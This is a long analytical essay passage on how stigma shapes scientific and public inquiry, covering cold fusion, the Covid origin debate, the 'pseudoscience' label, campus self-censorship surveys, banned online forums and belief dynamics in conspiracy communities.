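The excess heat may have been a measurement error. In an open cell, the electric current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which escape and carry energy away. Experimenters subtracted that energy, about 1.5 watts per ampere of current, when they calculated how much heat to expect. But if a tenth of the gas recombined inside the cell, it would release 0.15 watts per ampere that they hadn't accounted for, which would look like excess heat. Of the 18 experiments the 1989 panel examined, 13 showed no excess heat, and most of the positive results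 came from open cells.

Fifteen years later the field's leading researchers asked for another review. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) describes how 18 scientists judged their best evidence. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. Two thirds were unconvinced that nuclear reactions had caused it, one reviewer was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Researchers had detected helium, the supposed product, in only five of 16 cells that gave excess heat, at levels so low that it might have leaked in from the air. Most reviewers said the effects weren't repeatable and hadn't grown in over a decade. If experiments had been failing because they fell short of Scaramuzzi's 85% threshold, they should have become reliable by then.

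From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to look for cold fusion again. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of it, though they had struggled to create the conditions it supposedly needs. Messinger and colleagues object that this wasn't a replication either, because nobody has ever fully specified the original procedure. The objection is fair for 1989, but by now the missing procedure also counts against the claim, because nobody can refute an experiment without knowing how to do it.

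Curtis Berlinguette, one of the Google team's leaders, got a different kind of positive result in 2025. Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that Berlinguette's group fired a beam of deuterium at palladium, which produces some fusion even without extra deuterium in the metal, and raised the fusion rate by 15% by loading the palladium with more deuterium. The apparatus uses more than 10 trillion times as much energy as the fusion releases, and the result does not support the Utah claim.

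### What isolation did to the believers

The people who kept working on cold fusion formed a small community of their own. Perhaps several hundred people worldwide were working on it around 2004, according to Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion*, and about 150 had attended the previous year's conference. Goodstein thought their isolation had damaged their judgment. He thought they felt under siege and rarely criticised one another's experiments for fear that outsiders would use the criticism against them, so cranks flourished. Michael McKubre, one of the field's most respected experimenters, complained in 2008 that only one team had ever tried to copy the original experiment exactly, and later admitted that he had kept secrets too.

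An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outside sources. The cold fusion researchers don't quite fit that description, because they asked the Department of Energy to judge their evidence, and sceptics went on attending their meetings. But they had lost honest critics, on whom Pinker's account of science depends.

Price's record shows how that can affect a careful outsider. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a working cold fusion reactor. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee, and the lawsuit that followed ended in a settlement. Price concluded that the evidence from the lawsuit did not inspire great confidence. He had also bet sceptics that Rossi or an American company, Brillouin Energy, had something real. In 2019 the three physicists judging the bet decided that neither had shown this to be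 more likely than not.

Price's use of the idea of a trap also has a weakness. He tells readers who think him flaky, and haven't studied the evidence, that their reaction is a symptom of the trap. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) mentions that a journal had just rejected a paper of his on attitudes to the subject, "as if to prove his point". But editors also reject papers because they are weak, and no rejection can count against an account that treats every rejection as confirmation.

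The stigma was real, and it probably drove away good researchers. But if a reputation trap had been holding back a sound idea, results should have improved once money and respectable names arrived. After a decade of both, still no experiment works on demand.

### Where Covid-19 came from

The idea that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory got a bad name before anybody had much evidence, whereas cold fusion got one after many laboratories had tried the experiment. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned any suggestion that the virus did not have a natural origin as a conspiracy theory. One of the statement's organisers led a group that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a connection the journal set out only in June 2021.

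The label covered very different claims. Someone might suspect a researcher had caught a natural virus from a sample without believing anyone had built a weapon. President Trump's support for the laboratory theory also gave it a political side. In a 2021 New York Times interview, Pinker mentioned a law professor whose university had investigated him for raising the possibility. Pinker hoped the theory wasn't true but admitted it might be.

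In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals both remained possible origins of Covid-19, and asked for a proper investigation. Later that month President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on its origin, and Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. No decisive evidence had turned up in the meantime. But respected scientists had now said in a leading journal that the question was open, so people could ask it without being seen as cranks.

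The evidence scientists have gathered since then leans towards an animal origin. Studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, even among patients with no known link to it. Swabs from its stalls held traces of the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it, but researchers have found no infected animal from the market. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group had asked for. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

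The evidence did not justify the contempt shown for the lab-leak hypothesis in 2020, even if the virus did come from an animal. A hypothesis can be less likely than its rival and still need investigating. The harm this contempt did is harder to judge, because a friendlier reception in Western journals might not have persuaded China to open its records.

### Calling a theory pseudoscience

Price wants scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which he calls epistemic slurs because they express contempt for people as well as finding fault with their claims. In September 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. This theory, from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, says that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a whole with causal powers the parts lack separately. It implies that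 some simple networks could be conscious even while doing nothing.

The letter followed the first results of an adversarial collaboration between proponents of this theory and of a rival. Its signatories complained that news reports presented the theory as well-tested, when the experiments had checked only side predictions that other theories might share. They thought the central claim was untestable, and they worried about its influence on decisions about coma patients and abortion.

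Many researchers objected, including some who doubted the theory. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the word was far too harsh for the theory's faults, and Tononi's supporters pointed to predictions that experiments could refute. In 2025 the collaboration published its full results from 256 people, which contradicted important predictions of both theories.

The signatories' complaint about side predictions was serious, but readers can assess it without the label "pseudoscience", which mainly serves to warn young researchers and funders away. But the signatories made their accusation openly, so Tononi's side could answer it, whereas contempt expressed only in hiring committees and anonymous reviews goes unanswered.

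### Enforcing a rule that few people believe in

Colleagues can also feign contempt. Pluralistic ignorance, the mistake the Princeton students made about drinking, can keep an idea disreputable after most of a field has stopped despising it. This is especially likely if people punish dissenters to protect themselves, as in Macy's account.

Suppose a department has 20 members. Eight think a certain hypothesis is not worth discussing, and twelve privately think it deserves a test. The eight joke about it at lunch. Each of the twelve has heard only the jokes and assumes that everyone else at the table agrees. Staying silent might look like sympathy for the hypothesis, so six of them join in. With 14 people now joking, a new colleague would think that 70% of the department holds the hypothesis in contempt, when only 40% does.

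Mocking the hypothesis is also better proof of loyalty than politely agreeing that it is wrong, since a secret sympathiser would politely agree too. Secret sympathisers therefore have a special reason to mock it loudest. Even if everyone in the department behaves sensibly, a newcomer can learn very little from the mockery about what the department thinks.

An anonymous vote would expose this if the department announced the result to everybody at once. The 2004 review of cold fusion was close to an anonymous vote, because the Department of Energy removed the reviewers' names before passing on their comments. Two thirds of the reviewers were unconvinced, so scepticism about the claim was sincere. But almost all the reviewers thought that funding agencies should consider good individual proposals to test it, so they did not treat cold fusion as the "pariah field" Goodstein described. Eighteen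 reviewers are too few to show what physicists in general thought, and nine of them had spent a day listening to the believers. Still, many physicists may have rejected cold fusion but privately disagreed with the rule against studying it.

### Why researchers keep quiet

Google kept its cold fusion project confidential for about four years. Price met technology forecasters at a large national organisation who couldn't persuade it to list cold fusion even as an unlikely possibility. When an editor wanted to reprint one of Price's essays in an anthology of science writing, a physicist on the committee vetoed it. These cases are consistent with a trap, but companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, and the physicist may have thought the essay was wrong.

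Pinker thinks self-censorship is common on politically sensitive subjects. In Times Higher Education's *Academic cancel culture hurting scientific credibility* (2025), he says academics are particularly prone to it because many have insecure contracts or need promotion, and because they fear labels such as "racist" or "transphobe". In the 2021 interview he argued that the problem was growing, citing the number of cases reaching the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, a free speech organisation, and changes in students' attitudes.

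Those cases are a poor measure of silence because they involve people who spoke. If fear silenced everyone, there would be no cases. A rising count could mean that universities punish more opinions, that more academics voice unpopular ones, or that more of those in trouble know whom to contact.

People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Pinker said in 2021 that he manages his "controversy portfolio" carefully, partly because nobody needs an opinion on everything, and that he doesn't want to squander his credibility. Among the scientists who told Rohrer and colleagues that they had kept doubts about their own findings private, most said it was because they weren't sure enough. An uncertain researcher who says nothing about a highly controversial subject may be showing cowardice or good judgment, and we can't tell which from a survey that records only the silence.

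### When contempt is reasonable

Scientists have limited attention, and a subject's reputation is a quick guide to where it would be wasted. Price concedes that far more fringe ideas have come to nothing than have turned out like Marshall and Warren's. An editor who declines to send out for review the hundredth paper on a reactor that nobody can reproduce will usually be right.

There is also a case for caution about claims that could hurt people. Messinger and colleagues borrow their principle of prudence from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, must weigh the consequences of their errors. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price uses the principle to lower the bar for cold fusion, but it raises the bar for a claim that some ethnic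 group is naturally violent. Suppose acting on such a claim would do 1 unit of good if it were true and 9 units of harm if it were false. Then it would make sense to act on it only above 90% confidence.

That threshold applies to acting on the claim, not to testing it, because testing is how people find out whether they are above 90% or below 10%. The two are hard to separate in practice, since people can act on a published study long before anyone tries to replicate it. A field can address that danger by demanding larger samples and independent checks for harmful claims, without shaming anyone who asks the question.

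Pinker objects to shaming because it weakens trust in the conclusions scientists have got right. He said in 2021 that some people doubt the consensus on climate change because they sense that academics can be punished for unorthodox beliefs. His interviewer suggested that dishonest corporations and politicians were a likelier cause, and Pinker answered that it was both, but gave no measurement of either. But as with silence about cold fusion, agreement among scientists is strong evidence only if those who disagreed would have said so.

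Critics who reject a claim because its evidence is weak should be able to say what would change their minds. The geologists who rejected continental drift could do so, and the field accepted the theory once evidence met their objections. The US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, set a similar test for cold fusion when it gave about $10 million to eight projects. It wanted one experiment that works on demand and produces radiation that nuclear physicists would accept as a sign of fusion.

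## Do campus speech restrictions push ideas into more extreme groups online?

Pinker argues that people who can't discuss an idea at university take it to online groups where nobody criticises it, and it grows more extreme. If he is right, the social pressure that is supposed to get rid of wrong beliefs makes some of them worse.

### Mill's argument and Pinker's addition

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for letting people voice opinions that others want to suppress. The opinion may be true. Even if it is mostly false, it may contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. If the accepted view is completely true, people who never hear anyone contest it won't know the reasons for it. In time they also forget what it means, and it becomes what Mill called "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Pinker gave a similar list in a 2024 interview with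 *Reason* and thought it a shame that anyone still had to.

These reasons mostly concern the people who do the silencing and the public around them. Mill thought the greatest harm fell on "those who are not heretics", because they become afraid to think. He expected the heretics to have little influence. He wrote that social disapproval in the England of his day left their opinions to "smoulder in the narrow circles of thinking and studious persons", but today such a circle can recruit strangers through its own website.

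In the 2019 essay, Pinker argues that when universities suppress the careful, statistical version of a taboo claim, a crude version with a single cause and no exceptions flourishes outside them. His examples are arguments about capitalism, why some people are transgender, and how the sexes or ethnic groups differ.

Pinker gave Gillespie the example of Milo Yiannopoulos, a right-wing provocateur who argued that medical schools should keep women out because they will drop out to have babies. Pinker accepts that men and women differ on average in how they rank family and career. But suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of male doctors and 6% of female doctors leave medicine early. Women would then be more likely to leave, but 94 out of 100 would stay. There are also moral reasons to admit women even if more of them leave. Pinker complains that students never hear these replies if nobody on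 campus may mention the difference.

For this to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Universities, or people in them, really do stop students from discussing the idea.
2. Some of those students join online groups because of it.
3. Their views become more extreme there.
4. Their views would have become less extreme if debate on campus had been open.

Suppose 4,000 of a university's 10,000 students hold back an opinion, and one in 50 of them joins an online group as a result. If half of those who join become more extreme, and open debate would have prevented a third of these cases, then the restrictions have made about 13 students more extreme. This could matter a great deal if one of them turns violent, but surveys of campus speech count the students who hold back opinions, not the few who become more extreme because of it.

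### What students report

The largest surveys come from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns on the issue it measures. According to Cadenhead and Herszenhorn's Harvard Crimson profile, *Steven Pinker and the Fight Over Academia's Future*, Pinker has served on FIRE's advisory board. However, FIRE publishes its methods before it receives the data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that favors its campaign.

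For FIRE's *2027 College Free Speech Rankings* (2026), the polling company College Pulse surveyed 62,997 undergraduates at 262 American colleges between January and June 2026. Students picked the topics that were difficult to discuss openly and honestly on their campus. Half chose the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, 46% chose President Trump, 44% chose Charlie Kirk and 43% chose abortion, according to Christianity Daily's *Charlie Kirk Among Most “Difficult” Topics for College Students to Discuss*. A gunman killed Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University in September 2025, and 62% of students there chose him.

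Detailed wording is available for the previous year's survey, FIRE's *2026 College Free Speech Rankings*, which covered 68,510 students at 257 colleges. It defines self-censorship as holding back views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences, from the state or from anyone else. This definition covers both a student who keeps quiet to avoid prosecution and one who keeps quiet to avoid being left out of a party.

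| What students said they did or felt, spring 2025 | At least once or twice a month |
|---|---|
| Self-censored in classroom discussions | 65% |
| Self-censored in conversations with professors | 61% |
| Self-censored in conversations with other students | 59% |
| Felt unable to express an opinion because of how students, a professor or the administration would respond | 43% |
| Hid political beliefs from professors to try to get a better grade | 34% |

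The first and fourth rows differ by 22 points, although both concern withholding opinions on campus. Asking about "self-censorship" right after a long list of possible consequences may prompt students to recall more cases. The term also covers milder episodes than feeling unable to speak.

Formal punishment was much rarer. Three per cent of students said their college had disciplined them for expression, and another 11% said it had threatened to. Most of the silence therefore seems to come from how students expect other people to react, though a few well-known cases could frighten many students who are never punished.

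Students also want restrictions. In 2025 most opposed each of six hypothetical campus speakers, three chosen to offend conservatives and three to offend liberals. 74% would have kept out someone who had said that transgender people have a mental disorder, and 62% would have kept out someone who had said that the police are as racist as the Ku Klux Klan. In 2026 a majority again opposed each of the six.

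About 30% of students in 2026 thought using violence to stop a speech was acceptable, at least in rare cases. The figure was 18% when FIRE first asked, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The University of Chicago tops FIRE's new free-speech rankings* (2026). In 2025, when the total was 34%, 19 points came from students who answered "rarely acceptable", and only 2% of students thought violence always acceptable.

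### How far to trust the numbers

FIRE gives a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points for American undergraduates as a whole. That covers random sampling error but not bias in who signs up. In *The 2027 College Free Speech Rankings Are Here* (2026), College Pulse invites students to take surveys on its app and "get rewarded". Students who accept may be more political than their classmates, or have less money, and a larger sample doesn't correct for either.

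The figures for individual colleges are less precise. Claremont McKenna College, which came first in the 2025 survey, had 125 respondents, so a result of 50% there has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

The rankings also mix what students experience with what colleges put in writing. A college earns extra points for endorsing a well-known statement on free speech or promising not to take sides on political questions. Dartmouth College rose from 224th place to 35th in 2025, and eight points of its score came from rewriting its speech policies and adopting political neutrality. The share of its students who were confident in the administration also rose, but only from 20% to 27%.

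In 2025, 87% of the students FIRE surveyed chose at least one of 20 listed topics as difficult to discuss, but a topic can be difficult even if nobody is suppressing it. A conversation about Gaza may be hard because someone at the table has family there. FIRE surveys only students, so its results can't show whether people of the same age who went straight to work hold back less. Many of them presumably avoid arguing about abortion with their manager.

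### What teachers report

Pinker's argument depends on teachers as well as students, because someone has to give students the careful version of a taboo claim. FIRE surveyed 6,269 academics at 55 colleges for *Silence in the Classroom* (2024). It reports that 87% found it difficult to have an open conversation on campus about at least one contentious political topic, and that 14% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching, research, academic discussions or off-campus speech. Times Higher Education's *More US academics self-censoring to avoid controversy* (2024) reports that the topic most often chosen as difficult was the war between Israel and Hamas, at 70%, followed by racial inequality, at 51%.

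FIRE claims that academics censor themselves nearly four times as much as they did in the McCarthy era, when politicians hunted for communists in universities. In its 2024 survey, 35% said they had toned down something they wrote to avoid controversy, compared with 9% in a 1954 survey. But the earlier survey covered only social scientists, while FIRE included teachers of every subject. The comparison also shows little about how severe the threat is, because a professor who softens a sentence to avoid angry emails gives the same answer as one who does it to keep his job.

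Conservative academics were three times as likely as liberal ones to report censoring themselves, according to the Washington Examiner's *College faculty survey reveals conservatives not seen as ‘positive fit’*. While 71% of academics said a liberal would fit well in their department, 20% said a conservative would. This supports Pinker's account better than the McCarthy comparison does, because it suggests that students seldom hear one side's arguments from someone who believes them.

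### Restrictions from government

State governments, as well as students and administrators, can restrict campus speech. Florida's Stop WOKE Act limits what public universities may teach about race, national origin and sex. FIRE is fighting the law in court, but two of Florida's public universities ranked 21st and 22nd in its 2026 free speech rankings. FIRE's *Florida* (2026) explains that the ratings cover policies on student expression, not classroom teaching or what professors say. A state can therefore ban a lecture without lowering its universities' scores, except to the extent that students feel the effect.

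In 2025, Texas passed a law that limited campus protests at certain hours and the use of loudspeakers. A federal court blocked parts of it. *Texas Universities Earn F Rating on Free Speech*, from the advocacy group Texas Policy Research, also describes how Texas State University fired Thomas Alter, a tenured history professor, after he gave a political speech online. The university also expelled a student who had mocked Charlie Kirk's killing and cancelled a visit by a travelling museum of Black history. It fell from 112th to 259th out of 261 in the free speech rankings.

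Other universities punished people for comments on Kirk's death. Clemson University in South Carolina dismissed one employee and two faculty members over social media posts. Kirk's supporters faced obstacles too, since some universities denied recognition to student chapters of his organisation, Turning Point USA. In a separate FIRE survey after the killing, about half of students said they felt less comfortable attending controversial events or speaking about divisive subjects. Some may have feared losing their jobs or university places, and others may have feared being shot.

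Since President Trump returned to office in 2025, the federal government has put pressure on universities over diversity programmes and protests. By March 2025, the Department of Education was investigating 60 colleges over their handling of antisemitism. The government has also taken steps to bar Harvard from federal research funding. Pinker told *The Times* of London that the damage to Harvard could be catastrophic. Asked whether the government or the campus left was the greater threat, he said that "Trump has an army", whereas a Department of Romance Languages can do only so much damage.

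Pinker describes the campus left as an incubator of the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew up online. On his account, silenced students move to online groups and adopt cruder versions of their ideas. If so, the same should happen whoever does the silencing, including to students like the four Columbia University suspended for a year after an unauthorised pro-Palestinian event in 2024. An equally careful search might find that pressure from the right incubates more extreme groups on the left.

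### Do silenced students go online?

Pinker's evidence that students make this move is his experience with former students. At a panel in 2017 he described "often highly literate, highly intelligent" young people who drifted to the alt-right. A professor mostly hears from students who want to tell him their story. Someone who has joined an extreme group also has a reason to blame the university, because that sounds better than saying he liked what he read.

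Students don't necessarily feel freer to speak online. In FIRE's 2025 survey, 66% were uncomfortable expressing an unpopular political opinion on a social media account in their own name, compared with 59% for publicly disagreeing with a professor and 52% for giving their views in class. To speak freely online, a student would have to use a group where nobody knows his name. That fits Pinker's description of internet discussion groups, but FIRE's figures don't show how many students use them.

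Two kinds of student can end up in an extreme online group. One starts university with mild doubts about, say, feminism, finds that she can't raise them in class, and looks for somewhere she can. The other has been reading the group's posts since he was 15 and keeps quiet in class because he knows what his classmates would think of them. Both would tell a FIRE survey that they censor themselves. But only the first joined because she couldn't speak in class, so she is the only one a more open classroom might have kept out of the group.

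The move to more extreme groups can also happen offline. In 2021 Pinker joined the advisory board of the University of Austin, a new university whose founders wanted to protect free inquiry. He left a week after its launch. He later told Cadenhead and Herszenhorn that it was "stacked with right-wingers" and that everyone on its faculty and board had been cancelled. He said a viable university can't be "the university of the canceled". When people leave an institution because it has too few critics from one side, the new one they build tends to have too few from the other.

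### What a banned forum can show

Bans on online platforms offer a rough way to observe how a group moves, because the date of the ban is known and the posts before and after it are public. In June 2020 the discussion site Reddit closed r/The_Donald, a large forum for Trump supporters. By then many of its members had moved to their own website.

A banned group may look more extreme afterwards even if none of its members has changed. Suppose a forum has 900 mild members who each write one hostile post a month and 100 fierce members who each write ten. If 50 of the mild members and 80 of the fierce ones follow the group to a new site after the ban, the average rises from 1.9 hostile posts per member each month to about 6.5.

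| | Members | Hostile posts a month | Hostile posts per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| After the ban, on the new site | 130 | 850 | 6.5 |

Hostility per member has more than tripled because the mild members stayed behind, but total hostility has fallen by more than half. To find out whether expulsion made anyone more extreme, researchers have to follow the same accounts from the old site to the new one. Judging whether the public is better off also requires counting the people who no longer come across the forum.

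We could learn only a little about universities from even a careful study of Reddit bans. Reddit closes existing communities, whose members have often held their views for years, while Pinker is worried about students who have only just come across an idea. Members of a banned forum also lose their meeting place at once, whereas a student who keeps quiet in a seminar still goes to lectures, eats with classmates and hears other people's opinions every day. We can use bans to study whether isolated groups grow fiercer, but not whether arguing with a professor would have stopped someone from joining one.

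### Would open debate have kept them moderate?

The experiments on contrary evidence give Pinker some support. Guess and Coppock found that people usually move a little towards the evidence they see, even when it goes against their own side. In the chatbot experiment on gun control, one conversation with a chatbot that agreed with people left them about five percentage points more extreme than one with a chatbot that disagreed. That difference is a reasonable guess at how much more extreme a student becomes, in the short run, by discussing an opinion with people who share it instead of people who will argue against it.

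Mill conceded that the freest discussion often makes committed believers more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when their opponents proclaim it. He thought the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". If he was right, open debate in a seminar would do little for a student already close to the alt-right and much more for the other students listening.

Open debate also introduces the idea to people who would never have met it. Suppose that, in a year group of 1,000 where nobody discusses some crude claim about race, 50 students come across it online and 20 accept it. If the university holds a debate and all 1,000 hear the claim along with the objections to it, the debate does more harm than silence if more than 20 students accept the claim. If 500 would have met it online and accepted it at the same rate, silence would produce 200 believers, and the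 debate would do more harm only if more than 200 students accepted the claim. Pinker's case has therefore probably become stronger as more of student life has moved online, since more students would meet such claims without a debate.

Pinker's own career complicates his argument. His 2002 book *The Blank Slate* argues that genes influence behaviour, and includes many of the qualifications that he wants students to hear. According to Cadenhead and Herszenhorn, Politico Magazine named it in 2017 among the books that inspired the alt-right. If so, some people read Pinker's careful version and adopted the crude one anyway. The listing doesn't prove that the book changed anyone's mind, and its readers may already have had extreme views. But the careful version was easy to find in bookshops during the years when Pinker says universities were suppressing it.

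### Why people distrust universities

Open debate can only moderate people who take the other speakers seriously. Pinker thinks universities are losing that credibility. He told Times Higher Education that American higher education has lost its reputation faster than any other institution because it has been "enforcing orthodoxies and repressing disagreement". He also blames this for some people's doubts about climate change.

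Two of his examples don't involve silencing anyone. He told *The Times* that hundreds of public health experts had endorsed Black Lives Matter protests during the pandemic, and that they would not have done the same for a rally of Trump supporters. He also mentioned a science magazine that had endorsed a presidential candidate. Scientists lost the trust of people on the right by taking sides in public, which could have happened even at a university where everyone spoke freely.

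Distrust of universities has other plausible causes. Pinker himself complains about high tuition fees, growing bureaucracies, opaque admissions and doubts about what students learn. A family that paid for a degree that didn't lead to a job may distrust universities without having heard of a cancelled lecture. Some people may dislike them because most professors vote for the other party. In the 2024 interview, Pinker cited a Harvard Crimson survey in which 3% of the faculty called themselves conservative. Better protection for speech would not change that figure quickly.

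An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would describe the same climate study to everyone, but vary at random what they say about the university it came from. Some people would read that the university had punished a dissenting professor, others that its professors are mostly liberal, and others that it had raised its fees, while the rest would get no extra information. If only reading about the punishment reduced belief in the study, that would strongly support Pinker's explanation. If reading about the professors' politics reduced belief just as much, people would be reacting more to who works at the university than to what it forbids.

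### Does the argument excuse extremists?

Some critics think Pinker's account helps the people it describes. James Smith, a lecturer in literature at Royal Holloway, University of London, has written that Pinker and the psychologist Jordan Peterson "offer long-term validation" to a range of reactionary positions. On this view, telling extremists that universities made them extreme excuses them. It also lets any group threaten to become worse unless a university gives it a platform.

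Explaining why people do something is different from excusing it. Criminologists who link unemployment to burglary don't think burglary is acceptable. Pinker similarly replies that he defends the right to discuss ideas he rejects. But the objection does bear on what universities should do. If restrictions account for only a small part of the move to extreme groups, a university that invites a provocateur to keep students from joining them accepts the drawbacks of the visit for little benefit.

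### Limits that let other people speak

Most defenders of free speech, including Pinker, accept some limits. In the 2024 interview he said that protesters may hold placards or shout "you lie" during a lecture, but may not drown out a speaker or block the audience's view with a banner. Mill similarly thought that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

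Rules like these protect the exchange of ideas, because people who are afraid of one another don't argue. In 2020, an open letter asked the Linguistic Society of America to remove Pinker from its lists of distinguished fellows and media experts because of his public comments on race and policing. The society took no action. Pinker considered the letter an attempt to frighten people who disagreed with its authors, but some of its signatories also became afraid. Cadenhead and Herszenhorn report that many of the signatories, 42% of whom were students, received abuse online, including the message "They are going to pick you all off, one by one". Some worried that signing had damaged their job prospects.

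Limits on what people may claim are harder to judge. Imagine a seminar of 20 in which one student's insults have made six others stop talking. A rule against insults restricts how he can speak and lets the six rejoin the discussion. If the university also bans the question he was insulting people about, none of the 20 can discuss it, including any of the six who wanted to answer him. Universities sometimes ban discussion of a question when the problem is insults.

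### A test of the whole chain

To test Pinker's claim, researchers would have to follow the same students from before they arrive at university until after they leave. They would ask what students hold back, which online groups they use, and how strongly they agree with careful and crude versions of several taboo claims. For example, a careful claim could be that crime rates differ between ethnic groups, and a crude version that some groups are violent by nature. On Pinker's account, students who can't discuss the careful claim on campus should become more likely to accept the crude one.

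The study would also need random assignment, because students who keep quiet differ in other ways from students who speak. Many universities already assign new students to small seminars. They could randomly choose some seminars to debate a taboo claim, with a rule against insults and a teacher who knows the evidence, while the rest debate something neutral. Including some claims that offend conservatives and some that offend liberals would show whether the effect depends on who is silenced.

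The study would have to be large. If 2% of students would normally join an extreme group, and open debate halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 students in each arm of the study for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would actually need more, because students in the same seminar influence one another. Recruiting that many is feasible, since FIRE surveys more than 60,000 students a year, but keeping them in the study would be harder. Students who join extreme groups are probably the most likely to stop answering a university's questions. If the open seminars kept more of them answering, the debates would look less effective than they were.

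## What happens to beliefs inside online conspiracy communities?

According to Pinker, a student becomes more convinced of an idea in an online group because nobody there argues against it. The lack of criticism probably matters, but members also hear new arguments for what they already think, learn whom to distrust, and make friends they could lose by changing their minds. A refutation that overcomes one of these obstacles may not affect the others.

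### Becoming more certain together

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this group polarization and have observed it in laboratory discussion groups since the 1960s. They have two main explanations for it, which can both be true.

The first is that people pool their arguments. Five people might start out undecided about whether a government agency is hiding something. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the agency is hiding something as if it isn't, and becomes 60% sure. When they meet and share their evidence, their odds rise from 1.5 to about 7.6, and all five become 88% sure. None of them has reasoned badly, but people who had found evidence in the agency's favour had no reason to come to the meeting.

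If all five had got their evidence from the same video, they would have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 60%. In an online group, the video may reach a member as a clip, a meme and a friend's summary, and she can easily count it three times without noticing.

The second explanation is that members want to stand out. Someone who prides herself on being unusually alert to government lies joins a group and finds that everyone there is just as suspicious. To stand out again she has to take a more extreme position, and if several members do the same, what the group considers moderate becomes more extreme too, even without new evidence. Laboratory experiments usually use groups of strangers who meet once, so they can't show how far a group would drift over several years.

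### Not hearing outsiders and not believing them

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear outside voices, perhaps by accident, as when all of someone's friends read the same newspaper. Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices all the time but distrust them.

Showing people the missing evidence can burst an epistemic bubble, but Nguyen thinks it may strengthen an echo chamber. For example, a member might be 80% sure of some plot. Her group's leaders have told her that newspapers will attack the group if it gets close to the truth, so she thinks a hostile article is 90% likely if the plot is real and 60% likely if it isn't. When the article appears, her confidence rises to 86%. The facts in the article don't change her mind because she doesn't trust the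 newspaper to report facts.

An echo chamber member's mistake was to trust its leaders, perhaps years earlier. Nguyen therefore thinks that telling members to reason more carefully won't free them, and that getting out may require rebuilding their beliefs almost from the start.

A young white nationalist, the child of a leading figure in the movement, left it after repeated dinner invitations from a Jewish student at the same college. The arguments came only after trust had formed. But many other students had shunned the young nationalist, so it is hard to say how much the dinners would have achieved without that disapproval.

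### Theories that absorb their refutations

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) argue in *Conspiracy Theories* that such theories are "self-sealing", meaning that believers may treat an attempt to refute the theory as more proof of the plot.

Treating a denial as evidence of a plot isn't always irrational, since people who are hiding something do deny it. It becomes irrational when nothing could count against the theory. For example, a member who is 80% confident that a plot is real might think that, if it is, a hostile article is 90% likely to appear within a month, which makes silence 10% likely. If silence is 40% likely when there is no plot, a month without articles should cut her confidence to 50%.

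| What the newspapers do | Probability if the plot is real | Probability if it isn't | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a hostile article | 0.9 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Publish nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% |

If she instead says that the silence proves a cover-up, and would have said the same of an article, she is no longer using the newspapers as evidence. An observation can raise someone's confidence only if its absence would have lowered it.

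QAnon followers, who believe that Donald Trump has been secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers, could protect their beliefs from contrary evidence from early on. Their source was "Q", an anonymous poster who claimed to be a government insider and announced in October 2017 that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. She wasn't arrested, but Q also told followers that disinformation was necessary, so they could explain any failed prediction as a trick on the enemy.

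Flat-earthers faced a cleaner test in December 2024, when a Colorado pastor, Will Duffy, took several of them to Antarctica along with some of their opponents. If the earth is a globe, the sun should stay up there for 24 hours in midsummer, but it shouldn't if Antarctica is a wall of ice around the edge of the world, as on the usual flat-earth map. The travellers saw the sun stay up, and Jeran Campanella, who ran a popular flat-earth channel, said on camera that he had been wrong about the 24-hour sun. Other flat-earthers, who had stayed at home, called the trip a fake.

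Sunstein and Vermeule argue that conspiracy theorists typically suffer from a "crippled epistemology", meaning that the theory is reasonable to believe given the few sources they have. Rebuttals from outside won't reach them, so Sunstein and Vermeule recommend "cognitive infiltration", in which the government or its allies enter extremist groups and introduce other points of view.

Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that Sunstein and Vermeule sometimes use "conspiracy theory" for any theory about a conspiracy and sometimes only for the false and harmful ones. Some theories about conspiracies are true. The tobacco companies did conspire to mislead the public about smoking, and the CIA did give people LSD without telling them in its MK Ultra project. *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts* criticises the diagnosis behind Sunstein and Vermeule's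 proposal and finds their account of why such theories become popular implausible.

Infiltration also has a practical drawback. If members unmask an agent, they learn that they were right to think that somebody was watching them.

### When doubt is the embarrassing position

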